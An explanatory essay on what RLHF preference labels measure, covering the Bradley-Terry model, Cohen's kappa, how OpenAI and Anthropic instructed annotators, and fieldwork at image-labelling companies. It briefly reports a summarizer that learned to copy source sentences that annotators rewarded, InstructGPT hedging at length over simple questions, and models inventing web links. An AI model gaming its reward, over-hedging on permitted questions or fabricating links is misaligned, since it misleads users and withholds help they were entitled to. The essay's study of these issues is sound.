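# What Preference Labels Measure When Annotators Consult and Negotiate

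## How preference labels become a reward model, and what is assumed about them

A preference label records a person's judgment that one response from a language model is better than another, or a rating that serves the same purpose. Companies that build AI assistants pay annotators to produce thousands of these labels, which they use to shape how the assistant answers. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training also uses example answers and, in subjects like mathematics, automatic checks of whether the answer is right. Some preference labels now come from AI models instead of people, and the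 exact mix behind the latest systems is unknown.

People usually treat a human label as a measurement of which of two responses someone preferred. That reading rests on assumptions that developers seldom state. Most of them become clear once the training procedure is laid out.

### From a prompt to a trained assistant

A language model writes two or more responses to a prompt, the text a user types. An annotator reads the responses and marks the better one, usually with written guidelines that explain what "better" should mean. The guideline author is whoever writes those guidelines and answers questions about them, such as a researcher, a client or a policy team.

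Some interfaces let annotators grade the strength of their preference in eight steps, but Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that developers still reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. The training record contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, so it omits the annotator's hesitation and any question she asked a colleague.

Next, the developers train a reward model, which is a second language model modified to take a prompt and a response and output a single number, the score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on the forerunner of ChatGPT, trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the assistant writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores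 each one, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. Because the reward model is used in place of the annotators here, a mistake about what their labels meant carries over into the assistant's behaviour.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes another step between the labels and the reward model. When several annotators judge the same responses, someone has to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Often this step isn't needed because only one person judged the responses. OpenAI, for example, had most comparisons labelled by one contractor each, for reasons of cost. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the labelled pairs. It uses the same kind of labels, so the question of what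 they mean still applies.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from "A beat B" to a score for any response, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

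The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), so the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) drew this comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which brought the method to modern neural networks. Their annotators compared video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games.

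Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. Suppose the model scores A higher than B by 1. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If she chose B, the penalty is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by more. Over many labels, these adjustments cancel out when the gap equals the log odds of annotators choosing A. No single pair needs many labels, because the reward model generalises across similar pairs.

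Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can therefore give identical sets of preferences even if one dislikes every item and the other likes them all. A high score means that a response would probably be preferred to the alternatives, but all of the responses could still be bad.

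The 73% could mean that 73 people in 100 would pick A, or that one person would pick A on 73 occasions in 100. The formula is the same in both cases. Christiano and colleagues had one person in mind and treated the score as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". Developers of language models tend to rely on a different assumption, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) spell out in *How Humans Help LLMs*: the probability is the preference among the whole population, and each annotator's label is a random draw from that population. They say the field has adopted this assumption widely and "(unconsciously)".

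Both papers model annotators' departures from the ideal as random noise. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap. Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator either attends to the pair and draws from the population's preference, or flips a coin. Random answers shrink the gap but don't favour either response, so neither model can account for an answer from the guideline author about which response should win.

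### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Preference labels can't be checked against a known true preference, so researchers often compare different annotators' labels for the same pair of responses. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. It was 72.6% among the annotators who produced OpenAI's training data.

A raw rate includes luck. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching page for medical statistics, takes the case of doctors who review whether caesarean sections were appropriate. Two reviewers who answer at random, but who each say "appropriate" 80% of the time, will still agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that takes this luck out:

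kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two annotators might label the same 100 pairs, each containing a direct response and a cautious one.

| | Annotator 2 chooses cautious | Annotator 2 chooses direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses cautious | 65 | 15 | 80 |
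| Annotator 1 chooses direct | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 65 + 15 = 80 pairs, an agreement rate of 80%. Chance would give 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.47. If both annotators had split their choices evenly, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 80% would have given a kappa of 0.60. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) repeats rough bands that count a kappa above 0.75 as excellent and one below 0.40 as poor, but adds that the original bands were admittedly arbitrary. OpenAI's 72.6% agreement rate gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was 50%.

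Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. In Cohen's set-up, as Banerjee and colleagues describe it, the raters "operate independently". If two annotators agree because both asked the same person the same question, their agreement counts as beyond chance, just as it would if each had noticed the same flaw in a response.

### Three meanings of "independent"

That word needs some care, because people use it for three different claims about preference labels.

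Annotators are independent in the statistical sense when they judge without influencing one another. Cattelan treats comparisons as independent when a different person makes each one, and as probably dependent when one person makes several. In her running example, 303 students in Vienna compare six universities two at a time, which makes 15 pairs. Fifteen answers from one student give less information than one answer from each of fifteen students. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses at once, which yields up to 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these into the dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together.

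A second claim is that the preference exists before anyone asks about it. Lambert says his account of RLHF's foundations operates "on the assumption that human preferences exist in any form". In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption fails for many labels. They draw on decades of behavioural research in which people answer survey questions they have no opinion on, or build a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, so that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. They also examined two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect for what looks like a cleaning step, although the problem is probably worst for value-laden questions like harm. Ghafouri and colleagues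 accept that annotators probably do have stable preferences when one response is plainly better.

The remaining claim is about whether the judgment is the annotator's own or the employer's. Annotators are paid to label according to instructions. Lambert reports that before the work starts, the buyer and the data vendor agree on detailed documents covering priorities and corner cases. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned their model partly to "our preferences, as the researchers", because they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases.

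One of these claims can be true when another is false. Two annotators who apply the same strict rulebook without consulting each other judge separately, but neither reports her own view. If two friends argue about a poem until one persuades the other, each ends up with a judgment of their own, but they did not reach it separately, and perhaps neither held it before the argument.

Fitting reward scores to preference labels requires fairly few assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model can fit any reasonably consistent set of choices, including choices made by following a rulebook. The training loss treats the labels as independent judgments. If labels depend on each other only within each annotator's work, the main harm is that the dataset contains less information than its size suggests. An influence shared by all annotators is worse, because it shifts the scores themselves, and collecting more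 labels from the same team does not correct the shift.

Interpreting those scores as what people prefer requires further assumptions. Annotators must judge separately, since otherwise their errors do not cancel. Each judgment must also be the annotator's own. This requirement is fairly strict, because an annotator who reports the guideline author's view is not a draw from the population at all. The requirement that the preference already exist is less strict. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on, even if she forms it anew each time. The standard interpretation fails when a choice has no preference behind it or follows the wording of the question.

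### A question about a medicine dose

The claims can fail together, as in this invented case. A user with a headache asks how much of an over-the-counter painkiller an adult can take in a day. Response A gives the dose from the package leaflet and warns against exceeding it or combining the painkiller with other medicines. Response B gives no dose and refers the user to a pharmacist.

The annotator is stuck. Under her guidelines, she should reward helpful responses but also avoid anything that could cause harm, and her own judgment doesn't settle the matter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people may prefer a cautious answer in safety-critical domains and dislike it in casual conversation, and a headache question is a bit of both. The textbook also lists conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness among the common sources of error in preference data, and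 suggests more specific guidelines as a remedy. She asks the guideline author, who replies that where the leaflet states the dose, annotators should prefer the response that gives it with a warning. An answer to a hard case that annotators then apply to later cases is a ruling. She chooses A. The guideline author passes the ruling on to the team, and over the following weeks the other annotators choose the response that gives the dose over the one that refers the user to a pharmacist whenever a similar pair comes up.

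The resulting label can be read as a measurement of preference. A person compared two responses and found A better, and her choice is an imperfect sample of how people in general would choose. The label can also be read as a negotiated interpretation of a rule. It then records how the guidelines apply to painkiller questions, after an annotator raised the case and an author decided it. "Negotiated" is fair even though the author decided, because the annotator identified the case as hard and described it in her own terms, and the author may well have had no view on painkillers until she asked. If so, the author had no pre-existing preference either.

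The choice between these readings changes what the reward model's scores mean. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators, on their own, would have sent the user to the pharmacist. Their labels would put B ahead by 0.41, the logarithm of 60/40. After the ruling, 95 of 100 choose the dose, and A leads by 2.94. That gap indicates a near-unanimous preference for A if the labels are measurements, but if they are interpretations of a rule, it reflects how reliably the team follows the ruling and gives hardly any information about how many people would want the dose.

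Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time for from annotators who supply independent evidence. If the team is extending the guideline author's judgment, a label for the pharmacist is a mistake, and the author has good reason to overrule it. But overruling that label discards information if the team is there to supply evidence about what people want.

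The two readings can coincide. Perhaps most users would also want the dose, in which case the ruling matched the public's preference and the label will serve either purpose. The label alone can't show this, so someone would have to put the pair to people who had never heard of the ruling. The stored record contains the same prompt, chosen response and rejected response however the label came about. An outsider therefore needs to know how it was produced, and according to Lambert no open model, as of 2026, comes with its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

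## What developers report about guiding their annotators

Much of the public evidence on how developers guide annotators comes from four papers published between 2019 and 2022, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The researchers were describing their own data, so they had some reason to make it look good. They also differed on what good data was. OpenAI's researchers wanted annotators to judge as the researchers would, and worked hard on this after a disappointing first attempt, while Anthropic's mostly wanted annotators to follow their own intuitions. The instructions are in the appendices, and they sometimes complicate the main text's account.

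### From worked examples to office hours

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had annotators pick the best of four responses to a prompt. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a particular style, either happy or vividly descriptive. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The annotators worked through Scale AI, a data vendor. OpenAI's researchers explained the tasks to Scale with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

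In two bullet points, the researchers told annotators judging happy continuations to consider the moods of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even when its attitude is positive. Ziegler and colleagues write that the instructions for the style tasks "do not completely define the task", since annotators also learned from about 50 of the researchers' examples. Even in this fairly distant arrangement, annotators had to infer part of the standard from the researchers' choices.

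Scale first taught the tasks to a small group of trusted annotators and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed those items into its freelancers' work and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. The labels treated as correct in such checks are called gold labels. Here they were usually the ones the trusted annotators had agreed on, though Scale sometimes checked against the researchers' labels.

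Afterwards, two of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 items that five annotators had already answered. They did this for one style task and one summary task, with these results:

| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

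These figures come from the appendix. In the main text, the researchers give 38% and 46% as their own agreement with annotators. This looks like a mistake, because the appendix has the full breakdown and assigns those numbers to pairs of annotators. Chance agreement is only 25% with four options, so the raw rates are better than they look. Kappa between a researcher and an annotator is 0.25 on continuations and 0.17 on summaries. Between two researchers, it is about 0.5 on both.

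On summaries, the annotators agreed with each other more than with the researchers, though the margins of error are wide enough that this could be luck. The trained model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts. The researchers had instructed them to penalise invented information but hadn't mentioned copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. If so, the annotators shared a standard that differed from the researchers', which would plausibly explain the gap in agreement. Labels arrived during training, which made quality control hard, and the researchers failed to catch the problem.

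Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, say they changed their methods because of this mismatch. They returned to Reddit summaries, had annotators compare two at a time, sent the comparisons out in large batches, and kept a "hands-on relationship" with annotators. They define the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired annotators because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. Under Coyne's distinction, these annotators were extending the researchers' judgment.

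The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few annotators, talked through disagreements with them, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training, in which the website sometimes immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Once the main work started, 10–20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the people involved. Annotators could ask questions and discuss difficult comparisons with each other in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours, had occasional one-on-one video calls with annotators about disagreements, and fired the lowest performers.

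This contact gave annotators guidance that the written instructions could not. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance. According to the instructions, there are no hard and fast rules for trading these qualities off, and "this is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website."

For a related task, rating single summaries from 1 to 7, the researchers did add a written list of answers to questions from the first few annotators. One question was probably when to give a 6 for accuracy. A summary containing anything absent from the post could score at most 5, and one with no incorrect or misleading statements scored 7, which leaves no obvious use for a 6. The rubric refers puzzled annotators to the list. In this way, a small ruling prompted by an annotator's confusion can become part of the guidelines.

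### Agreement with the researchers, and among them

On summaries from one of the developers' models, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins overlap, so the difference may be chance, but annotators could in fact agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with one another. Suppose the research team has a typical verdict on each pair of summaries, and each researcher independently gives that verdict 84% of the time. Two researchers then agree on 73% of pairs (0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16), while an annotator who always gave the typical verdict would match any one researcher on 84%. Feedback from several researchers might well push annotators towards the team's typical verdict and away from any individual's view, including their own.

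Agreement was slightly lower across the whole training set, where Stiennon and colleagues estimate that annotators agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. When three annotators judged the same pair, taking their majority verdict raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Most pairs had only one label, though, because the researchers preferred to cover more comparisons.

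The researchers' agreement with each other also varied with the comparison. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same model trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% on the easiest, which paired a model's summary with a human-written one. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

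The jump to 95% suggests that discussion can change many verdicts, but the single sentence reporting it doesn't explain why the researchers came to agree. One may have pointed out an error the other had missed, one may simply have given way, or the two may have settled on a convention for similar cases. Stiennon and colleagues also don't say how many comparisons they discussed, how they picked them, or what each person had answered beforehand. The annotators had a chat room for the same purpose, but the 95% covers only researchers, and there is no matching figure for the cases the annotators discussed.

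Annotators sometimes influenced the researchers, too. On news articles, annotators preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries that came with the dataset. To check that this wasn't a mistake, the researchers examined a sample of the judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, annotators had rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher. The researchers read the annotators' written explanations for these cases and found them reasonable: 13 of the 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. A year earlier, OpenAI's researchers had treated much the same preference as a sign that annotators were judging the wrong thing. It is hard to tell from a label alone whether an annotator has misunderstood the standard or noticed something its authors missed.

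### Screening and reversed priorities in InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the onboarding and the shared chat room but used them for a much broader job. Annotators compared responses to almost any request a customer might type, including some requests on controversial subjects. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelancing site Upwork, and kept the team small partly to make close communication easier.

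Candidates first took a screening test. They flagged sensitive passages and ranked responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own answers on each task. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers therefore chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. The data show no sign that this made the annotators agree with each other more often. The team's agreement rate was 72.6%, while a second group, who skipped the screening, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

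The researchers kept revising the instructions as they found confusing passages and, in their words, "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". They asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

In the headache example, the response that states the dose should win under the training priorities because it is more helpful than the one that sends the user to a pharmacist. Under the evaluation instructions, a more helpful response beats a safer one only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes domains, which are listed as including medical advice. An annotator who thinks that stating a dose is even slightly riskier should now choose the pharmacist response. She could therefore give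 the same pair opposite labels within a few months without changing her mind about anything. The instructions also leave open whether a dose from the leaflet, with a warning attached, counts as riskier at all, and the researchers answered questions about edge cases like this in the chat room.

Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about their influence. They write that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, and that the annotators' preferences were shaped by the instructions, by the setting of a paid job, and by who was giving the instructions. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, and they suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. They didn't test this by collecting labels without the instruction, and they say the exact effect of different instructions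 needs more study.

### Anthropic's lighter touch

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by contrast, mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because they wanted to test a training method rather than define its goals. Annotators chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers hoped that a varied dataset and the wisdom of the crowd would serve them about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

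Early on, roughly 20 annotators produced about 80% of the data. The researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and did not select them for agreement. When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, which they call poor. If chance agreement was 50%, kappa was 0.26. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set.

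At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues invited the selected workers to join them on Slack, a workplace chat service. They describe its purpose as ensuring fair pay and hearing about problems. For example, when annotators reported that one type of model was slow to respond, the researchers raised the pay for working with it. This use of chat seems quite different from OpenAI's chat room for hard cases.

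The appendix makes the two look more alike. It reproduces "advanced instructions" that the researchers sent to selected workers over Slack. Most are ideas for conversations to try, but a few affect which response should win. One suggests asking for important information and then treating any factual inaccuracy as harmful. Without this instruction, an annotator might well regard a wrong date as unhelpful but harmless.

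A longer document for annotators has worked examples with the researchers' verdicts. In one, a user asks what it costs to fly from Dallas to Atlanta. A response that quotes $317 is "terrible" because the assistant can't look up fares. A response that admits this and guesses at a few hundred dollars is good. In another example, the researchers mark down a friendly reply about introducing a dog to a cat because it asks for details it doesn't need. Some people would find that reply helpful, but an annotator who follows the document would not reward it.

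Annotators didn't always follow the guidance. The same document includes a warning to be very suspicious of web links, since the model often invented them, yet Bai and colleagues found that annotators often preferred responses with links that didn't work. A written instruction is therefore weak evidence of what any particular label records, and a Slack message may be too.

The difference between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 77% is not good evidence that the chat room and video calls helped, because the tasks also differed. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators judged short summaries against a source text, while Anthropic's judged open-ended conversations on any subject, which leave far more room to disagree.

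### How many labels consultation changed

The papers are good evidence that consultation took place. OpenAI's researchers describe it in two papers with mundane details that they had little reason to invent, and Anthropic's researchers published the text of their Slack message. But none of the four papers gives the number of questions annotators asked, rulings they received, or labels that would have been different without this consultation.

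To measure how answers to annotators' questions affect the labels, a developer would need a dated log of the answers and labels on similar pairs from before and after each one. A count of the questions would not be enough, because one answer about painkillers might decide hundreds of further labels or none, depending on how often similar pairs come up and how many annotators read the answer. A group of annotators who never saw the answers would also help, because practice changes how people judge too.

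Agreement rates are a poor measure of how guidance changes annotators' judgment. Stiennon and colleagues answered questions, gave feedback and fired weak performers over the same period. Each of these could raise agreement with the researchers, but firing would do so by changing the pool of annotators rather than anyone's judgment.

The nearest thing to a before-and-after test is a check that Stiennon and colleagues ran for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in annotators' criteria. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a fixed model, and the researchers tracked how often annotators preferred one to the other. That rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests the overall standard was stable. But a ruling on a rare kind of case would barely change the average, and two rulings with opposite effects could cancel out. The check also can't detect the effect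 of guidance that was in place from the first batch, including everything annotators learned in training.

### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Later documents contain much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from five companies using ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators, and which goal took priority when goals conflicted. Most of the information came from early papers, chiefly the two from 2022 and Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2. The table summarizes the findings on selecting and preparing annotators.

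| Developer | Fullest account | Later documents, up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT paper, 2022 | Nothing further from GPT-4 onwards |
| Anthropic | Bai and colleagues, 2022 | General statements that outside platforms hire and manage the workers |
| Meta | Llama 2 report, 2023: tests of language skills and of understanding of the guidelines | Nothing further |
| Google | General commitments to good practice and, for some data, to diversity | Nothing on training or screening |
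| Alibaba | None | Brief labelling criteria for Qwen 2.5, nothing on annotators |

Even Meta's account may not apply to preference labels, since Chalkidis notes that the tests concerned people who wrote example answers. OpenAI's documents from after 2022 contain nothing about conflicts between goals.

None of the survey's ten questions covers how annotators got hard cases resolved, and Chalkidis's entry on InstructGPT leaves out the chat room. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about escalation, which means passing a hard case to someone with authority to decide it. Still, a developer that publishes nothing about preparing its annotators is unlikely to have published how it answers their questions. AI models now supply some of the labels that people used to, which may partly explain why developers publish so little. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's documentation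 for Claude 3 still lists choosing preferred outputs among the tasks of its data workers, and the company made a similar statement for Claude 4.

Chalkidis's coverage ends with GPT-5 and Claude 4, both from 2025. In a 2026 textbook, Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the whole process. Lambert's example of instructions for annotators is the document OpenAI released for InstructGPT, which was four years old by then.

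Lambert writes that a smaller data contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery every week. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks for calibration, narrowing down what they want and how to get it, and buyers expect to throw out more of the data from this period. Evidently, guidance continues and the standard is still changing while the first labels come in. The contracts' default terms often forbid the buyer to release the data, which helps explain why so little is public.

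As in 2019, there is also another company between the researchers and the annotators. Lambert writes of "translating ideas through data foundry businesses", the firms that organise the labelling. Many of the annotators' questions presumably now go to a vendor's staff first and may never reach a researcher, and the answers may never appear in anything the developer could publish.

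## What fieldwork in annotation companies found

Developers rarely describe what happens to an annotator's question once it reaches a data vendor. A few researchers have visited annotation companies or interviewed their workers, most of whom label images rather than compare chatbot responses. The basic difficulty these researchers encountered predates machine learning, and the classic account of it is about a clinic's records.

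### Garfinkel's coders

In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles selected its patients. Two graduate students read the clinic's case folders and filled in a coding sheet for each one, following written instructions. Garfinkel measured how often the two agreed and also looked at how they arrived at their answers. In 1967 he reported that the instructions weren't enough. As Lehn (2017) summarizes in *Ethnomethodology*, coders often needed "ad hoc considerations" that the instructions didn't mention. Garfinkel named some of these, including "unless" and "let it pass".

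In an invented example, a coder must record on the sheet whether the patient completed an intake interview. The patient's folder contains an interviewer's notes that break off halfway down the page, followed by a letter assigning the patient to a therapist. The instructions don't cover unfinished notes. The coder reasons that the clinic wouldn't have assigned a therapist without an interview, and writes "yes" despite the unfinished notes.

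She is probably right, but she has used her picture of how the clinic runs to fill in a sheet that was supposed to show how the clinic runs. A second coder with the same picture would also write "yes", and their coding would look reliable. A longer rule about unfinished notes would settle this folder, but coders would need the same sort of judgment to apply it to the next one. Similarly, an annotator who has to choose the "more helpful" response must rely on some idea of what an assistant is for.

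### Two companies and three projects

Garfinkel's coders filled the gaps themselves, but in a company with managers and paying clients, someone else may fill them. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) examines who decides what a label means. It draws on several weeks of fieldwork around mid-2019 at two companies that label images for clients. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour, then Argentina's minimum wage. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews in all, including some with managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images.

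One of the Sofia projects was for a Spanish client that wanted damage marked on photographs of cars. Annotators picked the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client had sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions and examples. Ali, an annotator who also ran the project day to day, answered questions on Slack and reviewed the pictures, although he didn't know what the client would use them for. (The names are pseudonyms.)

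When annotators' labels were visibly inconsistent, or the polygons weren't good enough, Ali called people into the office and worked with them for a few hours. Eva, the company's founder, valued these "alignment meetings" because she thought most problems came from people reading the requirements differently, not from laziness. She wanted "the standardization of everyone's understanding". This seems sensible, since a dent has no obvious edge and two careful people could easily draw it differently. The meetings brought annotators closer to Ali's and Eva's reading of the PDF, but nobody used them to revise the PDF itself.

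The Buenos Aires company had a project with almost no instructions. A large local corporation wanted vehicles at a gas station counted and classified from camera footage, and left the categories to the annotators. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst watched the first hour of video together. They lost count within minutes, so the team leader suggested agreeing on categories first. They settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they watched, annotators proposed adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and quality analyst approved. The group also discussed whether an SUV is a car and whether an ambulance needs its own category.

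This team seems to have had the most freedom of the three projects, but it used that freedom to guess what the client wanted rather than to ask what the footage contained. Elisabeth, the reviewer, said they weren't used to such ambiguity. Nati, the quality analyst, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". They had a strong reason to guess, because the corporation had given the same job to several companies and planned to sign a contract with the best. Ordinary projects with clear guidelines probably involve less guessing.

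To save time, Nati's team gave each annotator one category to count. She noticed that nobody would check anyone else's count, and she expected the client to refuse to pay for cross-checks. Labels from such a project have no agreement rate because only one annotator counts each category.

Back in Sofia, a third project used photographs of people for a facial recognition product. In a short email, the client told annotators to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, age band and ethnicity, choosing from seven options that included "Latino" and "Korean". The visiting researcher couldn't see how anyone could do this reliably and kept asking about it. Ali found the questions odd. When the researcher asked how he could tell that a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes. He said the project was easy to manage because nobody had asked him anything.

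The email gave no guidance on how to judge a stranger's age or ethnicity from a snapshot, yet a log of annotators' questions would have made this project look like the clearest of the three. Annotators supplied their own ways of judging without noticing, much as Garfinkel's coders did. If one of them had felt unsure, Eva said, the company would have asked the client, whose interpretation it usually followed.

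### The path of a question

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that annotators who are stuck normally ask her. If she can't answer, she asks the team leader, who may pass the question to quality assurance, which may take it to a contact person at the client. The client has the final say. Elisabeth added that the client surely had its own hierarchy for discussing such questions, so the contact person might not make the decision.

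Three or four people may rephrase an annotator's question before it reaches the client, and any of them could answer it instead of passing it on. The annotator can't necessarily tell whether the answer came from the client or from a team leader's confident guess about what the client wants. No one could work this out later either, because the companies didn't record who made each decision or why.

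At both companies, Miceli and colleagues found that people settled doubts more often by asking their superiors than by discussing them with peers or comparing labels. They call this imposition. In their account, clients have the authority to decide what images mean, and annotators accept this so completely that the client's categories seem self-evident. Elisabeth told them about an earlier project with clear instructions, in which she had been sure of her reading. When the client rejected it, she decided that "I had been wrong all along" rather than that the instructions were unclear.

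Some of this deference has a more innocent explanation. The client is building the product, so its answer to a question like how much of a dent to include in a polygon is correct more or less by definition. Annotators working to short deadlines also said that clear instructions made their jobs easier. But annotators deferred to clients about the faces too, and a client has no special knowledge of whether a stranger in a photograph is Latino. Similarly, with preference labels, a developer can decide what its assistant should do, but telling annotators to prefer a response doesn't make it popular with the public.

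### Rejected work in India

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, describe a similar hierarchy, based on a study with more annotators but no site visits. The three researchers, all at Google, interviewed 25 annotators in India between December 2020 and July 2021, along with 10 people who managed annotation work and 12 practitioners who used the results. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for self-driving cars. All had degrees, mainly in engineering.

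The companies typically had three levels of quality control. An analyst checked every attribute in every file, with one analyst for every four or five annotators. A senior analyst then checked a random sample, and a project manager did a final check before delivery. By then, accuracy was usually around 98%. This figure is the share of labels that the company's own checkers accepted, so its reliability depends on how well they understood what the client wanted.

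In one case, an annotator had labelled grass along a roadside, and the client rejected the work because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel. The guideline didn't mention this distinction, and in some images the two were hard to tell apart. The annotator objected that the distinction was often pointless, because a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimetres from any object it detects and so would never reach the verge behind a fence. The only response he got was that he was being lazy. He may have been wrong, since the client may have had another use for the distinction. But he had offered a reason for a different rule, and nobody seems to have considered it.

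Wang and colleagues report only one annotator who had a better experience giving feedback. He suggested adding a magnifying-glass icon to a client's labelling tool, and the client adopted it. The icon made the tool easier to use but didn't change what any label meant.

Pay and targets gave annotators little reason to argue. One annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 65. Rejected work had to be redone, and the redone images didn't count towards the target. Under those conditions, an annotator who expects a disagreement would do better to guess what will be accepted and move on.

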